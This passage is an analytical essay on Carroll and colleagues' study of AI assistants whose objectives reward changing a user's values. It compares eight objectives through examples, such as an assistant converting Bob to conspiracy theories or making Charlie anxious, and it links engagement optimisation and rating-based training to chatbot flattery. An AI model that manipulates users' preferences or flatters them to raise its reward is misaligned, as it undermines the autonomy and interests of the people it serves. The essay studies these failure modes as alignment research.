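Under both functions, doing nothing scores 5 higher than influencing the person at every step. But over ten steps, doing nothing yields a real-time reward of 50, while influencing the person at every step except the last yields 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. Maximizing real-time reward therefore leads to a policy that is 45 worse by both the original and the influenced values.

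This happens because real-time reward depends on where each function's zero is set, just as Ann's decision did when selling would change her values. The two functions differ only by a constant of 20, so they represent the same preferences between policies. If the 20 means the person would be much happier, one might still favour the influence. But Carroll and colleagues think the assistant should respect the judgement on which both selves agree.

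### Eight objectives

The assistant can also go wrong by sticking to the values a person starts with. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life and rate each step at −10. If the assistant judges everything by his initial values, it should push him into poetry and keep him there.

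They compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in which values rate each step:

| Objective | Values that rate each step | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those held at that step | Converts Bob |
| Final reward | Those held at the end | Converts Bob even if there is only one step |
| Initial reward | Those held at the start | Makes Derek a miserable poet, and keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one |
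| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had by then without the assistant | Cannot aim at better values than those, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time | Those held at that step, but the assistant may not alter how values develop | Allows only inaction in most of the examples |
| Myopic reward | Those held now, for the next step only | Serves clickbait, pushes Derek into poetry and limits what the assistant can do |
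| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has picked out as correct | Requires someone to pick it, and may still move the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could reach | Often allows only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues argue that some existing systems resemble these objectives, although the match depends on simplifying assumptions. Recommender systems that learn to maximise engagement over time come close to optimising real-time reward. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its finished answers comes close to optimising final reward, which may help explain why chatbots flatter their users.

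ParetoUD is their own proposal, and the letters UD stand for "unambiguous desirability". A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing)

for every reachable θ, where EU_θ is the expected total of R_θ. Among the policies that meet this condition, the assistant picks one that no other such policy improves on. It is therefore the test of improvement under every possible value, with doing nothing as the point of comparison. Like that test, it doesn't need a common scale.

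The objective permits some influence. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and would come to prefer whichever career the assistant encouraged. The assistant may encourage one, because stuck Taylor, Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher all think that either career is better than remaining stuck. Bob's selves don't agree in this way, and neither do Derek's, so in both cases the assistant must do nothing.

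The assistant may have to refrain from acting more often than it first appears, because selves who will never exist also have a veto. Suppose the assistant could teach Bob to recognise false claims. Natural Bob would welcome this, but the conspiracy theorist he could become would object. The lesson is therefore forbidden, even if Bob would become a conspiracy theorist only through the assistant's influence. It can also be unclear what counts as inaction. A recommender has to show something, and Carroll and colleagues admit that treating ordinary news as inaction in their clickbait example is somewhat arbitrary.

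ParetoUD can also permit influence that seems wrong. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. The assistant can make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. ParetoUD permits this policy, although Charlie then rates his days at −5 instead of −1. His anxiety comes with the new target, however much he drinks. When we compare two policies by a single reward function, a harm of this kind appears on both sides and cancels out. Real-time reward counts the harm, so maximizing it would not involve influencing Charlie. A rule that ignores the zeros therefore misses this harm, but a rule that uses them can favour an influence that both selves reject.

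Giang, the last of Pettigrew's characters, shows another gap. He values seriousness and thinks joking is a waste of time, but wishes he valued frivolity a little more. Spending time with his friend Gail would gradually change him this way. His present values may count against the time spent joking even though he wants the change it would bring. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions can only indirectly express a wish to be influenced, and they suggest letting people rate changes in their own values.

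### Why adding values to the state does not settle the matter

The standard treatment of unknown values made them part of the state of the world and averaged over them. We could try the same here by combining s and θ into a single state, with one reward function that depends on both. Carroll and colleagues consider two ways to interpret this.

On one reading, the reward at each step should come from the values the person holds at that step. That is real-time reward, which converts Bob. It also ignores that a step can change his values, so the step may rate differently under the values he has before it and the values he has after it.

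On the other reading, the single function may combine the evaluations in any way we like, and Carroll and colleagues prove that this is always possible. Given a score for each complete history, we can include the history in the state, set the reward to zero until the end, and then award the whole score. Real-time, final and initial reward all fit this form, whereas constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD restrict which policies the assistant may follow. Expected utility can therefore represent any score for complete histories, but it doesn't help us choose one.

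They support this by comparing Bob's case with Diana's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want, but once she has energy she is glad of the nudges and wants more. The numbers are the same as in Bob's case, with the nudge in place of the conspiracy theories. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would not want the assistant to convert Bob, and no rule based only on the numbers can give both answers.

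The natural reply is that the model leaves out a relevant difference, which is that Bob's new values depend on false beliefs and Diana's don't. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument partly relies on such omissions, and they mention rating each step as the person would with correct beliefs. This would help with Bob, but choosing to rate steps that way is already a decision about which of his evaluations count. The adjustment also wouldn't help with Derek, who may fully understand that he will hate being a poet.

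Two papers take the model further. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) starts from the view that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, and argues that we need a way to evaluate how preferences change. That would rule out treating inaction as automatically neutral, but we would still need a reason to treat Bob and Diana differently. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) moves from one user to a whole population, and examines how the strength of alignment interacts with changing circumstances, the connections between people and the differences among them. If people also pick up values from one another, an assistant that changes Bob may change what his friends come to want. A Pareto claim about the assistant's influence would then have to cover his friends too, even if they never use it.
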